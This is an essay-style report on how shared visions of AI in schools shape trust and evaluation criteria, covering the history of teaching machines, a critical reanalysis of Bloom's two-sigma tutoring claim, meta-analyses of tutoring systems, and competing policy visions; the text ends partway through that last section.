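# Sociotechnical imaginaries of AI in education: how shared visions shape trust, skepticism and standards of judgement

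## What is a sociotechnical imaginary, and why apply the idea to AI in schools?

A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared vision of a good future that people expect science and technology to bring about. The term comes from science and technology studies, a field that examines how technology and society shape each other. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced it in 2009 to explain why countries treat the same technology so differently. Researchers have since applied it to energy, medicine and cities. Some now apply it to schools, where governments and companies promote artificial intelligence (AI) as a way to improve teaching and prepare children for an automated economy.

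Jasanoff and Kim (2009) first applied the idea to nuclear power in *Containing the Atom*, which compared the United States with South Korea. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run out of control and had to be contained. The South Korean state made nuclear power part of a programme of national growth, an imaginary that Jasanoff and Kim call "atoms for development". Both countries faced the same shocks, including the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but responded very differently. One plausible reading is that an accident counts more against a government that has promised containment than against one that has promised growth.

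A second Korean case bears more directly on trust. In the mid-2000s the celebrated scientist Hwang Woo-suk turned out to have fabricated results in human cloning and stem cell research. Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling, in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, the proposal for the research project that developed the concept, cite a 2006 poll in which nearly 70 percent of South Koreans still wanted to give Hwang's team a second chance, provided the team really had the "indigenous technology" it claimed. In their view, the public understood the fraud but weighed it against a national aspiration to own the technology and catch up with richer countries. A single poll with a conditional question is weak evidence for a claim about a whole nation, but it illustrates the kind of effect the concept is meant to capture: people can agree on the facts and still reach different verdicts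 because they have different purposes.

The claim about schools is that a vision of what AI is for influences which results people count as success, and therefore whether they trust the technology.

### The definition, part by part

The early definition focused on nations and described imagined forms of social life and social order centred on innovative scientific or technological projects. In *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), which she edited with Kim, Jasanoff redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions rest on a shared understanding of a social order that advances in science and technology can make attainable and that supports such advances in turn. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of 306 papers that use the concept, points out that the revised definition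 allows companies, social movements and professional societies to hold imaginaries too. This matters for schools because a software firm or a teachers' union may have a more developed vision than the ministry. Several imaginaries can also coexist and compete in one society, as they do in education.

A sociotechnical imaginary must be "collectively held". According to *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, which Jasanoff founded, one person's vision does not qualify until other people share it and start working to make it real. For example, a head teacher may want an AI tutor in every classroom. That vision starts to become an imaginary if the staff, the governors and the local authority come to share it and begin to plan around it. However, Carrigan (2021), in *The voyages of concepts*, suspects that the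 collective character of imaginaries becomes harder to sustain when researchers look at anything smaller than a whole society.

"Institutionally stabilised" means that organisations have built the vision into things that last, such as budgets, laws, curricula and purchasing contracts. The vision then persists even after the people who started it lose their enthusiasm. For example, a budget line for AI licences stays in place when a minister resigns.

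"Publicly performed" means that people act the vision out in front of others, as in speeches, product launches and pilot schools that officials regularly visit. Matthew Paskins, in a 2017 review of *Dreamscapes of Modernity* for the British Society for Literature and Science, cites an example from the chapter on Rwanda, whose government had made information technology central to rebuilding the country after the genocide. At the opening of a telecentre, schoolchildren sang and performed a comic sketch they had written about how computers would transform their lives.

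Desirability most separates an imaginary from other ideas about the future. An imaginary describes a future that people could reach and prescribes it as one they ought to reach. That future need only be desirable to those who hold the vision. The same book traces how Cecil Rhodes's personal plans for mining, farming and the physical separation of races grew into a collective imaginary for South Africa. An imaginary can also centre on rejecting a technology. A project described by the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society studies how Austrians came to imagine their country as a place free of nuclear power and genetically modified food. By the same logic, a school system that defines good education partly by the absence of AI could hold an imaginary, as long as the refusal is shared, durable and tied to a picture of the life it protects.

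### How an imaginary arises and spreads

Jasanoff's closing chapter in the 2015 book follows imaginaries through four phases: origins, embedding, resistance and extension.

Sociotechnical imaginaries usually originate with an individual or a small elite. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner calls these early versions "vanguard visions", and Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, applies the term to two essays from 2024 in which the heads of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic described the future their technology would bring. Outsiders cannot easily check what a vanguard says about its own technology, which gives the vanguard an advantage. Many such visions still fail to gain wider acceptance. Hendriks and colleagues describe research on Swedish plans to remove carbon dioxide from the air, which technical experts and some policymakers supported but wider society never adopted.

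Embedding means attaching the vision to existing institutions, values and material things. This happens partly through consultations and regulations, and partly through stories that present the technology as the answer to a crisis. IBM and Cisco, for instance, promoted the "smart city" as a way to rescue cities from decline. In a school system, embedding might mean giving each pupil a device, adding a line to the teacher-training standards and having inspectors ask about both.

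Resistance can take the form of criticism or protest, and it often produces a rival vision. ChatGPT quickly provoked resistance in education. Mamlok (2024), in *Landscapes of Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Education*, recounts how some experts welcomed the chatbot as a route to personalised learning while others feared plagiarism, privacy breaches and racial bias. Several universities and school districts banned it, including New York City's schools, which dropped the ban a few months later.

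Extension happens when an imaginary spreads to a new setting, where it usually changes. Britain, Portugal and Singapore all imported what looked like the same model of innovation from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Hendriks and colleagues report that British planners confined it to a cluster around Cambridge, the Portuguese turned it into a nationwide network for overcoming a perceived lag, and Singapore made it part of a strategy of global alliances. Two education ministries that both announce "personalised learning with AI" may likewise mean quite different things.

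The phases overlap, and a vision may not pass through all of them. Imaginaries also decline, a stage that researchers have studied much less. The material remains of an imaginary can outlast it. In a school, these might be tablets, data systems and an unexpired contract.

### What an imaginary is not

Much of what people say about the future of AI in schools does not amount to an imaginary. The most closely related concept is hype. Researchers who study technological expectations examine the claims promoters make about future capabilities to attract attention, money and partners. For example, a company might tell a trade fair audience that its reading app will double pupils' progress within a year. That expectation is tied to one product, and poor results can discredit it. The broader vision of a classroom where every child learns at an individual pace may survive the app's failure, and it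 helps explain why the audience found the company's claim believable.

A forecast states what will probably happen, whether or not anybody wants it. "Most homework will involve AI by 2030" is a forecast, and a teacher can believe it and still dread it. In *Between Hope, Probability, and Practice*, Gaižiūnienė, Daniusevičiūtė-Brazaitė and Pučėtaitė studied how 50 teachers described future classrooms that use AI to include all learners, and separated the futures the teachers thought desirable from those they thought probable or merely plausible. An imaginary is mostly a vision of a desirable future, but it also involves a forecast, because its holders must believe that future is attainable.

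A media frame is a way of presenting an issue. A newspaper that covers chatbots mainly as a story about cheating identifies a problem and people to blame, but it doesn't commit anyone to building anything. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, the Harvard programme's introduction to the concept, similarly contrasts "media packages", which exist mainly in discourse, with imaginaries, which often accompany the active use of state power. If a ministry responds to the cheating stories by redesigning its exams around a picture of how young people should work with machines, an imaginary is probably involved.

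Ideology is the hardest of the related concepts to distinguish from an imaginary. An ideology is a general set of beliefs about how society should work, and it need not involve technology. The belief that schools improve when parents can choose between them is ideological in this sense. It might contribute to an imaginary, such as a plan for AI tutors that let each family assemble its own education, with the school as one supplier among several. *The governance of sociotechnical transformations to sustainability* (Beck, Jasanoff and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes imaginaries from discourses, because imaginaries involve purposeful action and the attempt to realise an aspiration through technology. In practice the concepts overlap, and the Harvard programme itself concedes that the differences between such concepts are hard to define in principle.

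### How researchers find one

Researchers have to infer an imaginary because no one writes it down as such. Most start with official texts. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) ask a list of questions about three manifestos on the risks of AI. What does the future society look like? Who wins and who loses in it, and which values come first? Does the technology continue a long history of progress or break with it? Is its arrival inevitable, or can people steer it? Researchers can ask the same questions about a ministry's AI strategy or the website of a company that sells software to schools.

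Texts have two weaknesses as evidence. Official texts favour the imagination of elites, as the Harvard programme warns in its *Methodological Pointers*. Close reading can also show how a vision is put together but not whether anyone believes it, a limit that Barkett acknowledges. To find out what teachers or parents think of a vision, researchers need interviews and observation, which can also reveal unwritten assumptions. Comparing countries also helps reveal these assumptions, by showing that something taken for granted in one country is done differently in another. The most convincing studies combine several kinds of material. Tafdrup (2020), in *Mediating imaginaries*, studied educational robots in Danish schools and found visions of the future in the robots themselves, in the way teachers talked and in policy documents from the OECD and the Danish Agency for Digitisation. This range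 of evidence makes it harder to argue that the vision exists only in the policy documents.

Speculative workshops instead ask people to invent futures. Google's report *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024) describes two held in Britain, one with 60 learners, mostly university students, and one with 34 educators, mostly high school teachers of science and mathematics. Participants imagined a learner in difficulty and worked out how AI and social conditions might ease the problem or make it worse. Both groups valued personalised tutoring, from a human or a machine. The educators also warned that learners could come to depend on AI and lose their autonomy. Many of the learners were already keen users, and the host was a company that builds these tools, so the workshops are weak evidence of how common such views are. They do show that the same people can be both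 hopeful and worried. A hands-on workshop for Finnish teacher educators, the subject of *ChatGPT and imaginaries of the future of education*, likewise produced calmer and more detailed visions than the utopias and dystopias of popular debate.

However, a workshop can only reveal ideas that could develop into an imaginary. No budget or law supports what 34 teachers imagine in an afternoon, so it does not yet meet the 2015 definition.

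### AI in schools, and what it means to trust it

Educational AI is any AI system that people use for teaching, learning, assessment or running schools. The oldest prominent kind is the intelligent tutoring system, software that models what a learner knows and adapts tasks, hints and feedback to it. Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request, reached most classrooms only after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Other systems mark essays or draft comments on them. *Welcome to Class* (Linderoth and Stenberg, 2025) lists generative AI alongside tools that are less visible to families: learning analytics, which track data on how students work, the prediction of student performance, and data-driven school development. Some of these tools are student-facing, meaning that students use them directly, while only teachers or administrators see the others. A parent may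 reasonably accept a program that helps plan lessons but object to a chatbot that talks to a nine-year-old.

In this report, trust means willingness to depend on a system or an institution when a mistake would matter. People can use a system without trusting it. A student may consult a chatbot every evening and still check each date it gives, and a teacher may use a marking tool only because the school requires it. High usage is therefore weak evidence of trust. Skepticism means withholding trust until stated conditions are met. A skeptical parent can say what would change their mind, such as an independent trial or a guarantee about who sees the data. Someone who would refuse the tool whatever the evidence is not a skeptic in this sense, and their objection may rest on a principle that no trial could settle.

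Teachers and students can have different reasons for trusting AI. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), a study of teachers and students in American K-12 education (kindergarten to the end of secondary school), found that teachers tended to think about the whole classroom while students thought about their own outcomes. Both groups said that the student-teacher relationship affected whether they would trust and use an AI system. Some apparent trust in software may therefore be trust in the adult who chose it.

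The teachers and students in that study were applying different evaluation criteria, meaning the outcomes or properties by which someone judges a tool. Test scores are the familiar example, but time saved, privacy and independence of thought are also criteria. *AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes* (2026) argues for considering cognition, agency, emotion and ethics together. A tool can do well on one of these dimensions and badly on another, so somebody has to decide which counts most.

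### From vision to trust

A sociotechnical imaginary might affect whether people trust AI in schools by shaping how they judge it. A vision of the future would give AI a purpose in school, and that purpose would suggest a criterion for judging the tool. The criterion would determine what evidence people accept, and they would decide whether to trust the tool based on that evidence.

A hypothetical program reads students' draft essays and writes comments on them. One school district has embraced a future in which AI frees teachers from routine work. It therefore sees the program as a way to save time, and naturally judges it by the hours of marking saved, provided the comments are no worse. Officials ask teachers to log their time and a panel to compare a sample of the program's comments with those of experienced staff. The logs show four hours saved a week, the panel is satisfied, and the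 district trusts the program enough to buy it for every school.

A neighbouring district wants young people who can form and express their own thoughts, so it cares about unaided performance, meaning what students can do once the tool is taken away. The time logs would not matter to its officials. They ask for an essay written in class, without the program, some weeks after students have stopped using it, and compare the results with those of classes whose teachers wrote the comments. Suppose the students who had used the program write slightly worse, and the district declines to buy it. The two districts have reached different judgements of the same program, though neither is mistaken about the facts, and more data of the kind each already has would not make them agree.

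The example is simplified to show the chain clearly, and real cases will be messier. Two people can share a vision and still choose different criteria. An exhausted teacher may care about saving hours without having any vision of the future. A serious objection to the whole approach is that shared visions may only describe such judgements, not explain them. But the chain can be tested. If it holds, people with different visions should ask for different evidence about the same tool, and a change in the official vision should change the tests that tools must pass.

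Distrust can also change the shared vision. Mamlok, drawing on the work of Cathrine Hasse, stresses that imaginaries are not static, because people test them when they use the technology. In Hasse's example, the developers and future users of a humanoid robot both begin with ideas of how it will work, and the users revise theirs once the robot is in the room. Suppose parents in the first district notice that their children struggle to write in examinations, complaints pile up, and officials restrict the program to teachers. A year later, the district rewrites its strategy to focus on protecting independent writing and hardly mentions saved hours. Anyone who read only the final strategy would miss that the distrust came before the new vision, so it matters whether the district wrote down the criterion before the results came in or only after the complaints.

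## Where did the promise of a personal tutor for every child come from?

Inventors have promised since the 1920s that machines would let each child learn at an individual pace. By the 1960s the promise was a private tutor for every child, and technology companies now say generative AI will provide one. The promise came before any good evidence for it. In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that tutored students scored about two standard deviations higher than students taught in ordinary classes. Later studies of tutoring have rarely found an effect close to that size, but people who build and sell educational software still treat it as the goal.

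### From teaching machines to computer tutors

Sidney Pressey, a psychologist at Ohio State University, showed a prototype of his "Automatic Teacher" in 1924. Audrey Watters quotes his description of it in Hack Education's *The Automatic Teacher* (2015). The machine was about the size of a portable typewriter and showed a multiple-choice question in a small window above four keys. When a student pressed a key, the next question appeared, and a counter at the back recorded the correct answers. Raising a lever kept each question in the window until the student found the right answer, which turned the test into a lesson.

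Pressey already sold more than a dozen standardised tests, which took teachers a long time to score. He promoted the machine as a way to free them from this drudgery for "real teaching", and in 1932 he predicted an "industrial revolution" in education. By then the machine had failed. It went on sale in 1930 for $15, more than half of what it cost to educate an American student for a year, and the manufacturer stopped production with 69 of the 250 machines unsold. Pressey never found enough schools or investors to share his vanguard vision.

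The behavioural psychologist B. F. Skinner took up the idea after visiting his daughter's mathematics class in 1953. Watters recounts in *The Engineered Student* that he was dismayed to see some children finish early and squirm in their seats. In *Teaching Machines* (1958), Skinner argued that the world could not meet the growing demand for education just by building schools and training teachers. He thought Pressey's machines had mainly tested what students had learned elsewhere. His own machines taught new material in very small steps, and students had to compose their answers. To learn to spell "manufacture", for example, a child copied the word, picked out the parts it shares with "factory" and "manual", filled in missing letters and then wrote the word in a sentence. Skinner estimated that four years of spelling would take 20,000 to 25,000 such steps, which a child could cover in 15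 minutes a day.

Skinner also made the comparison that has dominated the field since, writing that the machine's effect on each student was "surprisingly like that of a private tutor". The machine kept the student active, held back new material until the student had understood the old, offered only what the student was ready for, gave hints and rewarded right answers at once. This list describes how the machine worked and includes no measurement of how much students learned from it compared with a tutor.

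The promise took its modern form in 1966. Patrick Suppes, a philosopher at Stanford University, had set up a laboratory there with help from IBM, where children took mathematics courses on computers. Suppes, *The Uses of Computers in Education*, predicted that within a few years millions of schoolchildren would have what Alexander the Great had enjoyed as a royal privilege, "the personal services of a tutor as well-informed and responsive as Aristotle". Suppes, *Plug-in Instruction*, defined the problem as one of cost, because educators agreed that individual teaching was best but a society that educates everyone could not afford it. He conceded that the advantages of individual teaching were "partly demonstrated and partly conjectured".

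Suppes's working system was much more modest than a tutor like Aristotle. An elementary school near Stanford had eight teletypes, which are electric typewriters connected to a distant computer by telephone line. Each pupil spent five to ten minutes a day on about 20 exercises, on a topic the teacher had already taught. Pupils who got more than 80 percent right moved up to harder exercises the next day, and those who got fewer than 60 percent right moved down. He admitted that he chose these thresholds by intuition. In one six-day trial, fourth-graders went from 53 percent correct to over 90 percent and more than halved the time they took. He gave no comparison group, so the children might have improved as much with pencil and paper.

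Suppes also described a system that could hold a real dialogue with a student, but it existed only as an elementary prototype. He wrote that to build it, programmers would have to make a computer understand the meaning of a sentence. The comparison with Aristotle depended on this ability. Generative AI now largely provides it, which helps explain why the promise came back so strongly after 2022.

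Other people soon shared the vision. Since 1960, engineers at the University of Illinois had been developing PLATO, which delivered lessons through terminals connected to a central computer. *Technology is knocking at the schoolhouse door* (Silberman, 1966), an article in the business magazine *Fortune*, quoted a New York school superintendent who called public education "the last great stronghold of the manual trades". Pressey had used almost the same image in 1932, but the superintendent ran schools and could buy machines for them.

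During the 1970s and 1980s, researchers built the first intelligent tutoring systems. Kulik and Fletcher (2016) explain in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* that earlier programs responded only after the student had given an answer, whereas these systems also help while the student is still working. If a student solving 3x = 12 writes x = 9, an earlier program marks the answer wrong. An intelligent tutoring system can recognise that the student subtracted 3 instead of dividing by 3, and give a hint about that step. To do this, it needs a model of the student, a model of the subject and a set of rules for choosing what to do next.

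### What Bloom's two sigmas measured

In 1984, Bloom, of the University of Chicago, published "The 2 Sigma Problem." Sigma is the symbol for standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Bloom claimed that tutored students scored two standard deviations higher than students in ordinary classes. Since no country could afford a tutor for every child, he challenged researchers to find ways of teaching groups that worked as well as tutoring.

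His claim is an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation of the results. Suppose an ordinary class averages 60 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, and a tutored group averages 80. The effect size is (80 − 60) / 10 = 2. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about 97.7 percent of the ordinary class will score below 80, so the average tutored student stands at about the 98th percentile of that class.

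A percentile is a rank, but people often misread it as a percentage improvement. A handout for teachers from Effective Teaching says that those who use Bloom's methods will be "98 percent more effective" than conventional teachers. In the example above, the average score rose by a third.

The evidence came almost entirely from the dissertations of two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Paul von Hippel (2024), in Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, reread both and was surprised to find small but well-designed experiments. Anania and Burke randomly assigned children in the fourth, fifth and eighth grades to ordinary classes, "mastery learning" or tutoring. They taught the younger children probability and the older ones map-making, because the children knew nothing about either subject. After three weeks, the tutored children did score about two standard deviations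 higher than those in ordinary classes.

But the tutored children also had mastery learning, in which students take a quiz at the end of each unit, and those who fall short get feedback and further teaching before they take another. By the third week of Anania's experiment, the tutored children's scores rose by 30 percentage points between the first quiz and the second. Burke estimated that the extra work added about an hour of teaching a week. The tutors had also trained in how to explain, question and encourage, while the other teachers had not.

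The third group lets us separate some of these effects. Children who had mastery learning in a whole class, without a tutor, scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher than children in ordinary classes. Neither student tested tutoring on its own, so the remaining 0.9 or so covers tutoring and everything that came with it. Kulik and Fletcher divide the total slightly differently, with 1.2 for mastery learning and 0.8 for the rest. By either estimate, more than half of the famous effect came from mastery learning, which a teacher can use with a whole class.

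Even the remaining 0.9 is open to dispute. The computer scientist Kurt VanLehn examined the dissertations for a 2011 review of tutoring research. In a passage reproduced on the blog Isegoria, he reports that tutored children had to score 90 percent before moving on, while children in the mastery classes needed only 80 percent. In his view, this difference alone could explain the tutors' advantage. Von Hippel reports that the passing score for tutored children was 80 percent in Anania's study and 90 percent in Burke's, so VanLehn's explanation may not hold for Anania's experiments. VanLehn also notes that in five of the six experiments each tutor taught three children at once. Bloom's claim about one-to-one tutoring therefore rests on a single experiment, with an effect size of 1.95.

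Bloom took many of his figures from a summary of educational research by Herbert Walberg, who put the effect of tutoring at 0.40. Bloom included that estimate in his table but labelled it as remedial tutoring by other pupils, and put his students' higher figure of 2.00 at the top. The essay's well-known graph of three neat curves was a hand-drawn illustration and did not plot any data.

### What later studies found

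Most research on human tutors has found effects close to Walberg's figure. Von Hippel cites a 1982 review of 65 studies, with an average effect of 0.33 standard deviations, and a 2020 review by Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan of 96 randomised studies, with an average of 0.37. An effect of 0.37 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 64th, which is a large gain for a school programme. None of the 96 studies found an effect as large as two standard deviations. VanLehn's 2011 review found a larger effect than the other two reviews, with a median of 0.79 across ten studies, which falls to 0.68 without Anania's experiment.

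More surprisingly, VanLehn found that programs which respond to each step of a student's work raised scores by 0.76 standard deviations, almost as much as human tutors. Programs that respond only to the final answer raised them by only 0.31, according to the summary of his results in the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*. Kulik and Fletcher report that the conventional view had been about 0.3 for simple teaching programs, 1 for intelligent tutoring systems and 2 for human tutors. The gap between computers and human tutors had nearly closed, mainly because the estimate for human tutors had fallen so far. A company can therefore say with some justification that its software rivals a human tutor, while customers who remember Bloom imagine a far larger benefit.

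Kulik and Fletcher then combined 50 evaluations that compared intelligent tutoring systems with conventional teaching. The median effect was 0.66 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to the 75th percentile. But the results varied greatly with the type of test and the number of students.

| Evaluations of intelligent tutoring systems | Number | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|
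| Test developed locally for the evaluation | 38 | 0.73 |
| Both types of test | 3 | 0.45 |
| Standardised test | 9 | 0.13 |
| Up to 80 students | 26 | 0.78 |
| 81 to 250 students | 10 | 0.53 |
| More than 250 students | 13 | 0.30 |

Part of the reason is dilution. Suppose a program that teaches only fractions raises scores on fractions questions by 20 points and doesn't help with anything else. On a fractions test with a standard deviation of 10, the effect size is 2. If fractions make up a tenth of the state mathematics test, the same learning raises the total score by only 2 points, which is an effect size of 0.2 if the standard deviation is again 10.

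The same thing happens with real students. In a 1997 study of an early algebra tutor, the effect size was 0.99 on tests that matched the program's emphasis on problem-solving and 0.36 on standardised multiple-choice tests. The problem-solving tests may be the better measure if a school wants its students to solve unfamiliar problems and the state test includes few of them. But the 0.99 alone is no reason to expect state results to rise nearly as much.

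The influence of study size is harder to isolate. Most of the evaluations that used standardised tests were also large studies of one product, Cognitive Tutor, in American school mathematics, so the lower half of the table partly repeats the upper half. Small studies may also look better because those with disappointing results go unpublished. Published evaluations averaged an effect of 0.67 and unpublished ones 0.46, although that gap could be due to chance. The largest study in the review followed 9,840 students in seven states for a year and found an effect of 0.20.

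Two small evaluations did reach Bloom's figure of two standard deviations. Both tested a "Digital Tutor", funded by the military research agency DARPA, that the US Navy used to train information technology specialists. The effects were 1.97 in a group of 40 trainees and 3.18 in a group of 24, on locally developed tests. Fletcher was an author of both evaluations. The results suggest that a computer tutor can produce gains this large, at least with a few adults, months of training and a test that closely matches the course, none of which an ordinary school has.

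The results for children are less encouraging. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of intelligent tutoring systems* (Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, 2013) reviewed 26 reports on school mathematics and found no harm overall and "perhaps a small positive effect". Kulik and Fletcher put the overall difference at about 0.05 and report clearly negative effects in two studies designed to help lower achievers.

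Human tutoring also loses much of its effect when schools buy it in bulk and cannot control how it is done. Von Hippel describes four large American districts that paid private companies $1,100 to $2,000 per student between 2008 and 2012. Students got about half an hour a week, often in groups and outside school hours, and many did not attend. Only Chicago's students benefited, with an effect of 0.06. Some Chicago high schools later tried a far more intensive programme run by Saga Education. Trained tutors worked with two students at a time for 45 minutes a day, at a cost of $3,500 to $4,300 per student. The programme raised mathematics scores by 0.16 to 0.37, doubling or even tripling what students normally gained in a year. The comparison suggests much of the loss comes from cutting hours and attention. If so, large programmes can work, but they will be expensive as long as the tutors are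 human.

### How the number became a benchmark

Within two years of its publication, other scholars were citing Bloom's essay about once a week, and they have cited it more than 2,000 times in the past decade. Albert Corbett, one of the researchers behind Cognitive Tutor, wrote in 2001 that such systems were "solving the two sigma problem". VanderVeen (2014), in *Personalization and the 2 Sigma Problem*, used the essay's thirtieth anniversary to present it as a challenge for personalised learning. In May 2023 Sal Khan, the founder of the online teaching organisation Khan Academy, showed Bloom's hand-drawn graph in "The Two Sigma Solution", a talk promoting Khanmigo, a tutor built on generative AI.

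Google's researchers made the promise without the number. In the 2024 report that also described the British workshops, they looked forward to "a personal tutor for every learner and a teaching assistant for every teacher", but noted that classrooms were still far from this. Ross, Priyadharshini and colleagues observe in *Imaginaries of responsible Generative AI in secondary education* that such promises echo those of earlier decades. Pressey offered teachers something close to the assistant in the 1920s, and Suppes offered children something close to the tutor in 1966. Governments have made similar promises, as South Korea did with its personalised AI textbooks.

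Suppes described this vision 18 years before Bloom published his number, so the number cannot have created it. Pressey had mainly promised to save teachers' time, and Suppes had called end-of-course tests "blunt and insensitive instruments" that gave little guidance on how to improve teaching. After 1984, Bloom's number gave the field a standard that anyone could quote. It compared a tool with a human tutor working with one child, using the child's test score as the outcome. This standard did not measure whether a program helped a class to argue well together or made pupils want to come to school.

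The standard also left out half of Bloom's findings. In the subtitle of his essay, Bloom described a search for "methods of group instruction", and his students had already found one in their experiments, mastery learning. Software developers borrowed its quizzes and feedback, and von Hippel thinks tutoring software owes more to these than to tutoring itself. But developers sold the result as a tutor. One plausible reason is that the idea of a tutor for every child already appealed to people far more than frequent quizzes did.

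Researchers rarely compared software with a human tutor. Kulik and Fletcher excluded studies that did, because they wanted to know how intelligent tutoring systems compared with conventional teaching. The choice of comparison greatly affects the result. In a 2014 review of college studies that they cite, students who used these systems scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than students who had no teaching and 0.37 higher than those in conventional classes, but 0.25 lower than those who had a human tutor. A parent whose child would otherwise get no help and a parent who could pay for a tutor might therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same software. Developers of generative AI tutors also have to choose what to compare them with in their trials.

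### Can a wrong number be a useful target?

Critics think the benchmark has done damage. No More Marking's *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading* sums up its consequences as "Flawed research, bad policy, wasted billions". Matthew Kraft, an education researcher at Brown University, argues more narrowly that Bloom led researchers to expect unrealistically large effects. Kraft found that most educational programmes have an effect of 0.1 standard deviations or less. Saga's tutoring was one of the better programmes, but even its best result was less than a fifth of what Bloom seemed to promise, so a school board that had expected two standard deviations might well have cancelled it.

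Von Hippel, who has criticized the number more thoroughly than most, still defends its influence. He credits Bloom's challenge with helping to inspire tutoring programs such as ASSISTments and MATHia, and compares it to science fiction that leads people to build real things. The case for tutoring also doesn't depend on Bloom. *To Address Pandemic Learning Loss, Evidence Points to Tutoring*, a reply to von Hippel in Education Next, defends the American districts that spent pandemic relief money on tutoring. An average effect of 0.37 is a respectable reason to do so.

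The defence is convincing for researchers but much less so for buyers. An engineer who aims for 2.0 and reaches 0.4 has still built something useful, but a district that pays for 2.0 and gets 0.1 has lost money, a year of its pupils' time and probably some of its teachers' trust in the next product. Khan addressed both audiences in his talk, because he set out an ambition for AI and also advertised a service that people could buy.

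Von Hippel proposes a lower target for AI tutors: a gain of a third of a standard deviation on a broad test, at low cost and for large numbers of students. He would call that "a huge triumph". His target is far more realistic than Bloom's, and the broad test would reveal if a program worked only on its designers' own test. But the target is still based on individual test scores, and meeting it would not satisfy a parent who worries that a child is learning to depend on the machine.

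## Which visions of AI's purpose compete, and who promotes them?

The personal tutor is the oldest prominent vision of AI in schools, but it competes with at least six others. Governments, unions, companies and campaigners disagree about what AI is for, partly because they disagree about what is wrong with education. Researchers use the term "problematisation" for how promoters of a policy or product define the problem it should solve. A personal tutor addresses the problem that one teacher cannot attend to 30 children at once. It is less useful to a minister who fears that another country will lead in AI, or to a parent who thinks children already spend too long on screens.

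Rahm and Rahm-Skågeby (2023), in *Imaginaries and problematisations*, propose studying visions and problems together. The table lists both for each of the six competing visions, though few real documents fit within a single row.

| Vision | What is wrong | What teachers do | What students do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief for teachers | Routine work takes up too much of teachers' time | Direct the tools and spend the saved time with students | Get more attention from their teacher |
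| National competitiveness | The country may run short of people with AI skills | Learn about AI and bring it into every subject | Prepare to become skilled workers and inventors |
| Wider access | Many children get poor teaching or none | Adapt the tools to local needs | Learn in their own language, wherever they live |
| Human-centred education | Companies and narrow measures decide what education is for | Help to design and govern the tools | Exercise their rights and take part in decisions |
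| Protected childhood | Technology weakens attention, effort and relationships | Teach in person and supervise any later use of AI | Learn to persist and to work with other people |
| Refusal | AI, or the industry behind it, harms education | Teach without it | Learn from people |

### Relief for teachers

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with 1.8 million members, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction in partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The AFT said the $23 million programme would train 400,000 educators over five years, about a tenth of the American teaching workforce, and put them "in the driver's seat". The union described teachers as "overwhelmed", and Michael Mulgrew, who leads its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), hoped that AI would help with lesson planning and leave teachers "more one-on-one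 time with their students". Pressey offered teachers much the same relief in the 1920s. But the union also wants teachers to influence how companies build the tools.

The training goes beyond saving time. Education Week (2026) describes a March 2026 session where about 50 teachers learned to build AI "agents", programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Jing Liang Guan, a Brooklyn science teacher, wanted one to check lessons for gaps and confusing wording. A teacher who revises a lesson after such a check may work longer, so a log of hours saved would not show the benefit.

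The companies have a commercial interest in the partnership. In its announcement, OpenAI also pointed educators to ChatGPT for Education and its other programmes. The Independent reports that the AFT and another teachers' union that takes company money set similar terms: educators design and lead the training, the courses cover tools from several companies, and the unions own the materials. These terms make it harder for a company to turn a course into an advertisement for its product. But they do little to challenge the assumption that teachers should use AI at all, because a course on using it well starts from that assumption.

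Teachers can also form a vision of AI without a company's involvement. *ChatGPT and imaginaries of the future of education* describes a five-hour workshop in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, where nine Finnish teacher educators tried the chatbot in groups of three and discussed it. One participant thought its feedback on an essay was generic but liked that it took ten seconds, since teachers with many long essays to read cannot give individual comments. Another suggested that students could request the feedback themselves and then judge whether it was relevant.

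The second suggestion turns a way of saving time into an exercise in self-assessment, which the Finnish curriculum already emphasises. Finnish teachers choose their own methods and do not have to prepare students for standardised tests, so they may have fitted AI into a vision of good teaching they held before ChatGPT existed. The study cannot establish this, because it had nine volunteers from one university department and no comparison group from a country with more testing.

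### National competitiveness

On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (2025), which made developing an "AI-ready workforce" a goal of federal education policy. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances AI Education for American Youth* (2025) describes the aim more bluntly as maintaining American "global dominance" in AI. In this vision, students are future workers and innovators, and teachers need training both to teach about AI and to use it in teaching all other subjects.

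The order shows how a government begins to embed a vision in institutions. Trump set up a task force, led by the director of the White House science office, that included the secretaries of education, labour, energy and agriculture. He told it to organise a national AI competition for students and find companies and other partners to develop online lessons. The education secretary had 90 days to explain how schools could use existing federal grants for AI teaching materials, tutoring and career advice. The labour secretary had to expand AI apprenticeships and set targets for young people's participation in federally funded courses.

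The order provided no new money for schools, relying instead on existing grants and industry commitments. The Independent reports that more than 100 companies had signed up to help. Much of the federal vision therefore reaches classrooms through companies that may also want to sell products to schools.

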